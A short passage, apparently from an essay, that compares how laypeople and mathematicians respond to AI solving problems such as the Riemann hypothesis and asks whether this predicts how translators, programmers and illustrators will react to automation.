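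Most people, unlike mathematicians, cannot judge a proof about prime numbers and must rely on what others say about it, so trust and social cues should matter more to them. They also lose nothing when a machine solves the Riemann hypothesis, which Yates admits will not change many people's lives. Mathematicians' reactions are probably a better guide to how programmers, translators or illustrators will react once AI can do the core of their jobs. The comparison is imperfect, though, because few other professions can check a machine's work so conclusively. A translator, for example, can still sincerely believe that the machine's version is worse.
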